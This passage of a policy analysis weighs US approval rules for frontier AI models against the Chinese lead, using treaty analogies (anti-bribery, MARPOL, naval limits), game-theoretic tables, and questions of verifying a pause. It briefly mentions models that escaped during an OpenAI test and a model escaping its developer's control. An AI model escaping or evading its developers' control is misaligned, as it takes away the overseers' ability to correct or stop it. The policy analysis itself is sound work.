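The share would probably also change as the lead shrank. A company can get close to the leader by copying it but can't overtake it that way, because it would have nothing better left to copy. The last month of a lead may therefore be harder to lose than the first. If the United States managed to stop distillation, American developers' lead would probably grow, but *s* would fall, and each month of waiting would then shorten their lead by more.

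When rivals copy released models, a release gate could lose a company customers while putting it further ahead in research. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead both in public and in-house, approval takes three months, and *s* is 50%. Chinese companies start copying the new model three months late, which sets them back a month and a half. The public lead shrinks to five and a half months, but the in-house lead grows to eight and a half because the American developer keeps using its model during approval.

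### The review periods on offer in 2026

The waits that companies and governments adopted or proposed in 2026 differ by a factor of more than six. They range from Anthropic's own 14 days, through the executive order's voluntary 30-day review, to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require. With months of 30 days and no delay passed to rivals, these periods would have the following effects:

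| Wait | Share of a 4-month lead used by a release gate | Share of a 7-month lead used by a release gate | Generation in which a development gate ends a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 7% | 15th |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% | 7th |
| 60 days | 50% | 29% | 4th |
| 90 days | 75% | 43% | 3rd |

Amodei's proposal is a development gate, so the last column applies to it. If it bound only American companies, a 90-day wait for each generation would, in the worst case, end a seven-month lead in the third generation. If the new model only doubled researchers' speed, and half the remaining delay passed to Chinese rivals, each wait would shorten the lead by about 23 days, and the lead would last until the tenth generation.

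An emergency order could use up more of the lead than any of these reviews. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, two consecutive suspension orders could last a total of 135 days, which is all of a four-month lead and 64% of a seven-month one. But officials would suspend only a model they thought dangerous, whereas a routine review delays every model.

Open-weight developers may not have to wait. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but not open-weight ones. If so, an American company could avoid a 30-day wait by publishing its weights, which would also let Chinese rivals study the model directly.

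Over several generations of models, whether a rule delays release or development matters more than how long the delay is. A 90-day release gate cuts a seven-month public lead to four months, however many models the developer builds. In the worst case, a 30-day development gate cuts the lead to four months after three generations, and the lead keeps shrinking with each generation after that.

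## Can rules be extended to competitors outside them?

The calculations so far assume that Chinese developers never have to wait for approval. When governments restricted bribery, pollution from ships and the size of warships, some competitors also stayed outside the rules, and the governments bound by them had to decide how to respond.

### Foreign bribery

In 1977, after hundreds of companies had admitted to questionable payments abroad, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Their foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and some governments, including Germany's, let companies deduct those bribes from their taxable income.

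American companies complained that they were losing business, and in 1988 Congress amended the law to require negotiations with other countries. Those negotiations led to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 46 countries now in the convention must punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad.

Signing the convention changed little at first, according to *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026). That changed in 2010, when members began to review whether each of them was prosecuting anyone. No country could block a report, even one about itself. Members brought 641 cases between 2010 and 2014, up from 259 in the previous five years.

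The convention still didn't cover companies from China, Singapore or Taiwan. All three invest heavily in Vietnam, as do members such as Japan and South Korea, so Vietnam is a good place to compare the two groups. Managers rarely admit to bribery, so Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, asked about it indirectly. They asked half the managers how many of three harmless things their company had done to register in Vietnam, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half got the same question with a fourth item added to the list, paying an "informal charge" to speed things up. Nobody had to say which items applied.

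Managers with the short list reported 1.629 activities on average, and those with the long list 1.882. The difference, 0.253, means about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe. The share fell from 30% before the 2010 reviews to about 22% afterwards among companies from member countries, but rose from 21% to nearly 27% among those from non-member countries.

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) try to explain that rise in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*. In their model, companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each earns less as more of them enter. A company can enter honestly or pay a bribe that guarantees access. When the treaty makes bribery riskier for some companies, fewer of them enter. The others can then earn more in that market, so a bribe becomes a better investment for them.

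They tested this on the Vietnamese survey from 2010 to 2017, which covered more than 1,500 foreign investors a year. After the reviews began, a larger share of new companies and capital came from countries that didn't enforce the convention. Companies from countries that did enforce it were also more likely to pay bribes through local subcontractors. So the treaty shifted some bribery to companies from non-enforcing countries and hid some of the rest.

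Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* describes the increase among outsiders as large enough to offset the decrease among members. By the percentages above, the increase would offset about three quarters of the decrease if the two groups were the same size. The convention also may not have caused all of the increase. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Jensen and Malesky suggested that bribery could have been rising throughout Vietnam, or that officials may have been demanding more in bribes from outsiders to make up for lost income.

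Crippa and his co-authors then looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They discarded those that the company's own government had been first to pursue, because otherwise the countries that prosecute most would look the most corrupt. For the remaining 658, they compared markets where members' companies faced little competition from outsiders with markets where they faced a lot:

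| Competition from outsiders | Change in members' bribery relative to outsiders' | Part due to members bribing less | Part due to outsiders bribing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −100% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | −143% | 100% | 43% |
| High | −286% | 100% | 186% |

The percentages are relative to the average number of cases before the reviews took effect. In the most competitive markets, outsiders added almost twice as much bribery as members gave up. This split depends on the assumption that members cut back equally in every market. If they cut back more where competition was stronger, the figures in the last column are too high.

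These studies suggest that an AI developer outside the rules may change its behavior when its competitors are bound by them. If American developers have to wait, a Chinese developer has more to gain by releasing a model quickly, and might skip some of its own safety tests to do so. Or it might take more time, since its rivals are waiting too. Although a bribe must be paid in time to win a contract, a careful AI developer can still win customers a month later.

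### Reaching outsiders through the courts

The United States also used its courts against foreign companies, mainly those that had listed shares or done business in America. In 231 cases in the worldwide data, American authorities were the first to pursue a foreign company for bribing officials in a third country.

Acorn and Allen's *Transnational Legal Spillover* tested the hope that these prosecutions would push the companies' own governments to act. It found no significant effect after accounting for how much each country exported to corrupt places. An American penalty on a Chinese AI developer might likewise change that company's behaviour without persuading Beijing to adopt an approval rule.

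Even a treaty with dozens of members didn't end the complaints about competition. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening foreign bribery cases for 180 days, according to ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*. The attorney general could make exceptions and extend the pause by another 180 days. The White House gave competitiveness as the reason in *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025). The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. An AI approval rule would face the same pressure, and a president could suspend it much faster than negotiators could bring in the countries whose absence had caused the complaint.

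### Ships in port

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. If a pollution treaty bound only ships registered in countries that signed it, owners could escape it by registering elsewhere. The main shipping treaties close this gap with a principle called *no more favourable treatment*. Under MARPOL, the 1970s convention on pollution from ships, members apply the rules to non-members' ships as far as necessary to ensure that "no more favourable treatment is given to such ships".

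An inspector in Rotterdam normally asks first for a ship's certificate. A ship from a country outside the treaty doesn't have a valid one, so the inspector examines the ship itself. If it doesn't meet the treaty's standards, the port can hold it until the owner has made repairs. Staying outside the treaty therefore saves the owner nothing on voyages to members' ports, and may mean a longer inspection.

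The principle works best for things an inspector can see in port. *Regime Design Matters* (1994), by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares two sets of treaty rules on oil pollution. Tanker crews often ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. But owners almost always installed required equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, because an inspector could check for it and a ship without it could lose access to ports.

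For AI, the closest equivalent to a port is a market. Each country that makes every seller wait for approval removes one more place where outsiders can sell first. Suppose an American developer makes half its sales at home, 30% in Europe and Japan, and 20% elsewhere. If only the United States has a rule, and it covers exports, a Chinese company can sell first in markets that make up 50% of the American developer's sales. If Europe and Japan adopt the same wait for all sellers, that share falls to 20%, whether or not China agrees.

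The remaining 20% would be harder to close. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). As a member, Brazil could still make Chinese sellers wait for approval, but governments that want cheap Chinese models and training programmes have less reason to adopt an American rule that would delay them.

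The shipping approach also doesn't cover models that are never released in the regulated market. A Chinese laboratory that uses a new model only for its own research would be out of reach, like a tanker discharging oil in mid-ocean. The approach could therefore require outside developers to get approval before releasing a model in that market, but not before developing one.

### Battleships and the escalator clause

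In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London that limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14-inch calibre. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January, so the three had to plan for a powerful rival that might exceed those limits.

Under the treaty, the 14-inch limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan didn't accept it by April 1937. The *escalator clause* covered the treaty's other limits. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded them, a member could exceed them too, but only as far as its security required. It had to tell the other members what it planned, and they had to consult each other to keep the departures small.

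After Japan refused the gun limit, the United States redesigned its North Carolina class to carry 16-inch guns. Britain had started early under the stricter rule and had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class. Changing them would have delayed ships it needed urgently, so it kept the smaller guns.

In November 1937, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The three members had heard rumours of such ships and asked Japan in February 1938 to promise not to exceed the treaty limit. After Japan declined, the members invoked the escalator clause at the end of March, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The United States used the full allowance for its Iowa class. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 unless another continental European country went higher.

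The clause let the members respond without abandoning limits altogether, and they didn't need proof of what Japan was building, because its refusal to answer was enough. But they still underestimated the size of Japan's ships by at least 15,000 tons. They also invoked the clause nearly five months after work on the *Yamato* started, and agreed on a new limit almost eight months after it started. That delay was tolerable for ships that took about four years to build, but it would be too long for AI developers whose whole lead is around seven months.

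### An escalator clause for AI

An AI approval rule could include a similar clause without any foreign government's consent. Suppose a development gate imposes a 60-day wait, but the wait drops to 14 days once outsiders are within three months of the best American model. Start with a seven-month lead, and assume as before that none of the delay passes to rivals:

| Generations approved | Lead with a fixed 60-day wait | Lead with the escalator clause |
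|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 4 | 1 month behind | 2.1 months |

The clause doesn't stop the lead from shrinking, but it provides more time. It is a public version of the promises companies such as Anthropic have made to delay only when their competitors are behind or equally careful.

Someone would have to measure the lead. The two-month and eight-month estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag fall on either side of a three-month trigger, so the length of the wait would depend on whose tests the law used. American developers would have a strong incentive to publicise a rival's best scores, while the rival might keep its strongest model secret, as Japan did with the battleship *Yamato*.

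A deeper objection is that the clause makes reviews shortest when the race is closest, which may also be when developers are taking the most risks. The naval treaty suggests a partial answer, because its members raised the limit to 45,000 tons instead of abolishing it. Similarly, an AI rule could keep a minimum review for the few most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, however close the outsiders get.

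### Why a treaty can have many members and achieve little

Getting outsiders to adopt the rule would be better than relaxing it. The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why this is hard. Nobody can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving.

A simplified version of Barrett's model has ten identical countries. A country that makes its developers wait loses 100, but the extra safety is worth 40 to every country, including itself. A country that waits alone has a net loss of 60, and two that wait together have a net loss of 20 each. Three that wait together gain 3 × 40 − 100 = 20 each, so three is the smallest group worth forming.

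A group of three is also the largest that lasts. If one of the three left, the other two would stop waiting as well, and the one that left would lose its gain of 20. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets 120 worth of safety without waiting. If it joined, it would get 160 but lose 100 by waiting, leaving 60. If all ten signed, each would gain 300, but any one of them could get 360 by leaving while the others kept waiting.

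Now suppose the extra safety is worth only 12 to each country. It takes nine members to make waiting worthwhile (9 × 12 = 108), so the lasting treaty has nine members:

| Value of one country's wait to each country | Members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 9 | 180 | 200 |

The treaty with nine members has more participants than the one with three, but it adds only 180 because countries had little to gain from cooperating in that case. The treaty with three members leaves 2,100 in possible gains unrealized. Barrett's main result is that few countries will sign when they would gain a great deal by cooperating, and that when nearly all of them sign, the treaty usually achieves little beyond what they would have done anyway.

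AI is a harder case than the example in one respect, because a country outside an AI treaty benefits from the added safety without waiting, and its companies can also take customers from those that wait. But most of the leading developers are in two countries, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. If both the United States and China see that waiting is worthwhile only when the other waits too, neither can leave and expect the other to keep waiting.

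### Penalties and minimum numbers

Barrett also studied ways to get more countries to join a treaty. One is to restrict trade with countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, did this from 1990 by banning members from buying the controlled chemicals from countries that hadn't joined.

Suppose each member of the ten-country treaty restricts trade with outsiders in a way that costs every outsider 10. When there are *k* members, an outsider that joins gains 40 in safety, pays 100 to wait, and escapes penalties of 10 × *k*. It is better off joining if

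40 − 100 + 10*k* > 0,

which means *k* must be more than six. With seven members, the remaining three do better by joining, and nobody then wants to leave. With four or five, the penalties are too weak, and the treaty shrinks back to three.

The difficulty is getting seven countries to join. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified it. Countries that sign early lose nothing while they wait, so signing early is safe. If that minimum is seven, the seventh country gains 180 (7 × 40 − 100) by bringing the treaty into effect and nothing by staying out. MARPOL needed 15 countries with at least half the world's merchant tonnage to take effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

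The Montreal Protocol example leaves out what trade penalties cost the countries that impose them. Banning trade in a few refrigerants was cheap. An American threat to restrict trade with China over AI might not be believed, because doing so would be expensive and China could retaliate. Under the protocol, richer countries also paid poorer ones to comply, which is sometimes cheaper than punishing them.

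A minimum number of signatories suits an AI agreement better if particular countries must be among them. An agreement that needed any 15 signatures could take effect without China, which would leave the competitive disadvantage in place. Congress could instead require approval for releasing models immediately, and require approval for developing them only once China adopted a similar development rule. American developers would then avoid the delays that add up from one generation of models to the next. But until China adopted such a rule, models used only inside companies, like those that escaped during OpenAI's test in July, would go without approval.

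### Three plans for an international agreement

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every country to join.

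The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The approval requirement is a development gate, but the ban on larger runs could last for decades. By the earlier estimates, the volunteers' BLOOM model would have needed approval, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 would have been banned because its training run was three times the limit.

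In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its own developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

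Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is the least detailed. As Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it, well-resourced developers in several countries would slow down or stop at the same time, provided they could check on each other. In practice, both American and Chinese companies would have to take part.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Certification of countries | Anthropic's conditional pause |
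|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must join** | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | No fixed list, but large markets matter most | Leading developers in several countries |
| **How members check compliance** | Inspectors track chips and monitor data centres | An international body audits national regulators | Not settled |
| **What happens to outsiders** | Chip export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their projects | Members restrict imports from them and may withhold chips | The pause doesn't start without the important ones |

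Certification most closely resembles the Montreal Protocol, and a small group of countries could start it. Its weakness is the size of the penalty. Nearly everything an economy exports will soon involve AI somewhere in its production, so participating countries would have to refuse most goods from any large country that stayed out. Few governments would do that to China over AI certification. A ban limited to AI services and software would be more believable, but it would give China less reason to join.

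MIRI's plan addresses outsiders most fully, but it also places the heaviest demands on its members. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and valuable uses of AI, and that governments currently lack the political will for it. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A country that doesn't share their view that superintelligence could kill everyone would find the plan's demands hard to justify, and would probably object to the possibility of other countries disrupting its projects by force.

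Anthropic's version of the pause imposes no burden until every important party has agreed, which makes it easy to support. Fudan's analysts noted that the company released Fable 5 five days after calling for the pause. The release is consistent with a conditional proposal, but it shows how little such a proposal restrains anyone in the meantime.

### Checking that signatories wait

Compliance with a release gate is fairly easy to check. If China promised that its developers would wait 60 days before selling a new model, American officials could compare the date on the model's certificate with the date it went on sale. They would find it much harder to check compliance with a development gate.

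Inspectors could monitor training by tracking the chips it requires. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the amount of training computation that needs approval and about five years to reach the banned amount. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but would struggle to reach the banned amount.

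At the same speed, however, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in three days. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as counting new ones. They would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. If China declared 95% of its chips, the other 5% could still be enough for a secret programme.

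The falling cost of training, which Kapoor and Narayanan saw as a problem for licensing, would also make these limits obsolete. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. But it would mean interviewing scientists about their work, and many researchers would find this part of the plan the hardest to accept.

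Internal use may be the hardest thing to check. An inspector in a data centre might tell that chips are running a model and not training one, but under a development gate would also need to know which model it was and whether the regulator had approved it. Neither government would readily let the other's inspectors examine its companies' best models, since a few copied files could wipe out the lead the rule was meant to protect.

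Fudan's analysts doubt that anyone can currently verify a pause. There is no agreed standard for verification and no independent body to carry it out, and thousands of smaller developers would fall outside any arrangement between the leading ones. The analysts also note that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, which foreign inspectors could not access. Models change every few months, so an agreement might be out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

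These are good reasons to expect some small-scale cheating, but an approval rule doesn't need perfect verification to reduce the disadvantage. A cheat that can hide only a small project can gain only a small project's worth of progress. The bribery convention got results with much weaker tools. Governments reviewed whether other members were enforcing their own laws, but didn't put inspectors in companies' offices. Similar reviews would be a good first step for AI, provided that, as with bribery, no country could veto the report on itself.

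### Where the US and China stand

The United States and China have discussed AI, but they haven't agreed to make any developer wait for approval. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24, 2026 that the two governments had just held another AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

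Trump and Xi met in Washington the next day. Their governments set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

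The summit produced no binding agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he still preferred voluntary commitments from American companies.

Trump's tone had changed by November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the same understanding as "minimum guardrails". According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders also wanted humans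 involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks.

As of early December 2026, no published text obliges either country to do anything about its developers. A guardrail could mean an approval rule, a ban on certain military uses, or a promise to notify the other country after an accident. The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. A country could use it to warn the other that one of its own models had escaped from a test, but the channel wouldn't delay a release or a training run.

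The United States also has leverage because it can restrict exports of chips that Chinese developers want. BigGo Finance reports that it tightened its limits on advanced chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. According to Barrett, a penalty attracts new members only if joining ends it. The chip limits would therefore give Beijing a reason to adopt an approval rule only if Washington offered to relax them in return, though they may slow Chinese developers either way.

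## Does the remaining gap matter?

Unless China adopts a similar rule, an American approval rule will leave some capable developers free to continue while others wait. The *remaining gap* is how much progress the waiting developers lose relative to those competitors. Whether it matters depends on what they are competing for. A company could lose some customers by being a few months behind, and in the worst case a country could lose a war. If the aim is to avoid a catastrophe that would harm everyone, coming first may have no value.

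### A third developer outside the rule

In the earlier example, two developers, A and B, shared a market worth 100, and both did better under a rule that made them wait for approval. Suppose a third developer, C, enters the market from a country where the rule does not apply. If all three skip approval, each gets 33.3. If A and B wait, C takes 50 and leaves them 25 each. Each developer that skips approval also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected loss of *x* for every developer.

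Without a rule, all three skip and A earns 33.3 − 3*x*. Under a rule that binds only A and B, C alone skips and A earns 25 − *x*. So A and B each gain from the rule if

25 − *x* > 33.3 − 3*x*,

which means *x* must be above about 4.2. If *x* is 10, as in the two-developer example, the developers earn:

| Who waits | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3 each | 3.3 |
| A and B | 15 each | 40 |
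| All three | 33.3 each | 33.3 |

A and B lose a quarter of their sales to C but are still better off, because only one developer is causing accidents instead of three. A rule can therefore benefit the developers it binds without binding all their competitors. But C benefits most. It earns 40 by staying outside the rule and only 33.3 by joining, so A and B can't expect it to join voluntarily.

Somebody also has to enforce the rule on A and B. Suppose a developer that skips approval always sells twice as much as one that waits. If A breaks the rule while B obeys it, A and C take 40 each and B takes 20. After accident losses, A earns 20, five more than it would earn by waiting.

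The threshold of 4.2 depends on the share of the market that C takes. If C took 40%, A and B would gain whenever *x* was above 1.7. If C took 80%, they would gain only if *x* was above 11.7.

The result also assumes that each unreviewed model adds to the total loss from accidents. If a single unreviewed model is enough to cause the whole loss, A and B suffer it whether they wait or not, and the rule leaves each of them 8.3 worse off with no benefit. C might also become more reckless once its rivals have to wait, much as companies outside the anti-bribery convention seem to have paid more bribes. The loss from C's accidents could rise to 21.7 if *x* is 10, but only to 6.7 if *x* is 5, before A and B would be better off without the rule.

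The example also assumes that all three developers finish equally good models on the same day. Today's unbound competitors are mostly several months behind the best American developers, so C would start with a handicap.

### Market share

C would probably need a long head start to sell twice as much as A. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. In the paper's main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, C would need a head start of about nine months to get two-to-one odds.

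A shorter head start has a much smaller effect. If three companies are level and two of them wait three months, the third company's chance of winning rises from 33.3% to 38.5%, and the other two fall to 30.7% each. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan didn't estimate the effect of a head start from sales. He chose it so that the companies in his model would put half their computing into research. He also left out foreign competitors.

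Fable 5's withdrawal in June also suggested that a company loses few customers in its home market during a short wait. More than one company can also succeed at once, since OpenAI still had a very large business while it was second to Anthropic in Ramp's data.

A company could lose more if its customers built complicated systems around a rival's model, or if the waits added up. A 90-day development gate would delay a developer by about nine months over three generations. If the developer started level with an unbound competitor, that delay would be enough to produce the two-to-one odds. A developer that started with a lead would have a much smaller problem.

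A developer that releases a model a few months after a competitor usually loses little business, but the loss could still hurt if it needs this year's sales to pay for next year's chips.

### Military and strategic advantage

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks even a short delay is too risky for the United States. In June 2026, he said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He warned that an "FDA for AI" could make the country lose the race. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, he criticised the push for federal agencies to approve models before release and wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

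Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos as being "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to acting on evidence of a problem. But he objects to a general approval process that Chinese developers would never have to go through.

Nobody knows exactly how long the leading country's lead is. Waiting one month would shorten a six-month lead to five months, but if the lead were equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, each month of waiting would add about eight percentage points to the chance of falling behind. That risk would be serious if the first country to reach some level of AI gained a permanent advantage.

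Amodei argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the stakes are at least as high as Sacks thinks. He expects powerful AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. A country without it, or even three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from World War II.

Yet he wants binding rules that would require outside testers to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

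Another way to protect the lead is Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, which would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and share AI's benefits, to give other countries a reason to join. If the chip controls lengthened the lead by more than approval shortened it, the coalition could wait for approval and still keep its lead. The plan is weaker against models that are already capable enough to be dangerous, because their owners don't need many more chips to run them.

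Amodei's comparison also concerns a gap of three years, and a 90-day wait is about a twelfth of that. The essay proposes requiring approval only for release, and the American military would probably be exempt from that requirement.

Losing even a single month would matter more if AI speeds up its own development. As a rough illustration, suppose AI's useful abilities double every year. A three-year lead would then make the leader eight times as capable. If they doubled every two months, a six-month lead would give the same advantage, and losing three months of it would cut that advantage from eight times to less than three times. Sacks's claim is therefore more plausible for a development gate during very rapid progress than for a release gate at a slower pace.

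Armies also need time to build a new model into weapons, train people and change their plans. A 2026 report from the bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models bring a strategic advantage, and China as betting that widespread adoption and putting AI into physical systems will matter more. If China is right, a country with the better model could still lose to a country that made more use of a slightly older one.

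Leadership might matter in peacetime too. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's views on China to religious dogma and accused it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. One piece of contrary evidence is that China launched an international AI organisation in July while its best models were still behind America's, so a country evidently doesn't have to be first to influence the rules.

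### Does giving up safety rules buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea that a country becomes safer by removing rules to win the AI race. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that the country that gets ahead is more secure.

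He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. A country that permanently gave up its safety rules would have gained an advantage lasting less than a few years. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and cites environmental standards that he credits with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

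Abiri's third argument is that removing the rules creates dangers that grow over time. In his account, attackers get better tools for hacking and disinformation in the near term. Later, more people get help making biological weapons, and eventually companies race to release systems that nobody can control. Each government cuts its own rules when it sees the other doing so, which leaves both countries more exposed. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the final 2023 chatbot rules dropped the draft's requirement for blanket licensing in advance.

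The evidence on whether leads last is more mixed than Abiri suggests. Chinese models have stayed several months behind American ones, a lag that a gap in test scores doesn't measure. Any particular American ability spreads quickly, but by then American companies have usually had a newer one. A country could reasonably value staying a few months ahead even if it can never get much further ahead.

Abiri's argument about innovation also fits some rules better than others. Clear safety standards might attract investors, but that wouldn't shorten a 60-day wait for approval. He makes a good case against abolishing safety rules for the sake of speed, but it doesn't settle whether a particular approval rule prevents enough harm to justify its delay.

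Rapid copying might even make companies less eager to race. In an extreme version of Gan's model, every company publishes its research findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so the companies slow to the pace they would choose if they acted together. Real companies keep secrets, and the model leaves out foreign competitors, which published findings would help. Still, if a rival can copy each advance within a few months, a company or country has less to gain from rushing to make it.

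### A catastrophe that harms everyone

If a Chinese developer's model helped somebody start an epidemic or escaped the developer's control, Americans would be in danger whether their own companies were seven months ahead or two months behind. Those who worry most about such disasters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore care less about how far the rule makes the developers it covers fall behind than about the developers it doesn't cover.

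One could conclude that a national rule is pointless. That follows only if one careless developer is as dangerous as several. Suppose each of three developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and approval would cut that to 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

| Developers with approval | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Two | 6.9% |
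| All three | 3.0% |

Binding two of the three developers achieves about two thirds of what binding all of them would. The unbound developer is now the main source of danger, but the rule has still made everyone safer.

The calculation changes if nobody knows how to build a certain kind of system safely. If the two bound developers stop and the third builds it seven months later, the rule only delays the catastrophe by seven months. That delay could still be valuable if people used it to find a solution, repair vulnerable software or negotiate with the third developer's government.

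Competitors may also slow down when one of them does. In Gan's main scenario, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing they use for research would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company keeps to the limit, the other two slow down somewhat, but the risk falls only to 57%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of what the common limit would.

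The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't a measurement. If the figure were 25%, the common rule would still cut the risk to about 4%. Gan calculated what happens when one company in three holds back. A rule that bound two of the three would presumably do better, but how much better depends on whether the third sped up.

Fear of a shared disaster may not make that last company stop. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), if a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, that harm doesn't affect each one's decision about whether to go first. Companies can then rush to release a system even though they expect to end up worse off. The result applies to races with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else. It resembles the version of the three-developer example in which A and B suffer the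 whole loss whatever they do. If a developer can lower the chance of disaster by waiting, the harm does affect its decision.

### What race models say about a cautious leader

The size of the lead can affect how likely a catastrophe is, even if it would harm everyone equally. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its ability minus its level of safety precautions, *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its *s* is its chance of avoiding disaster.

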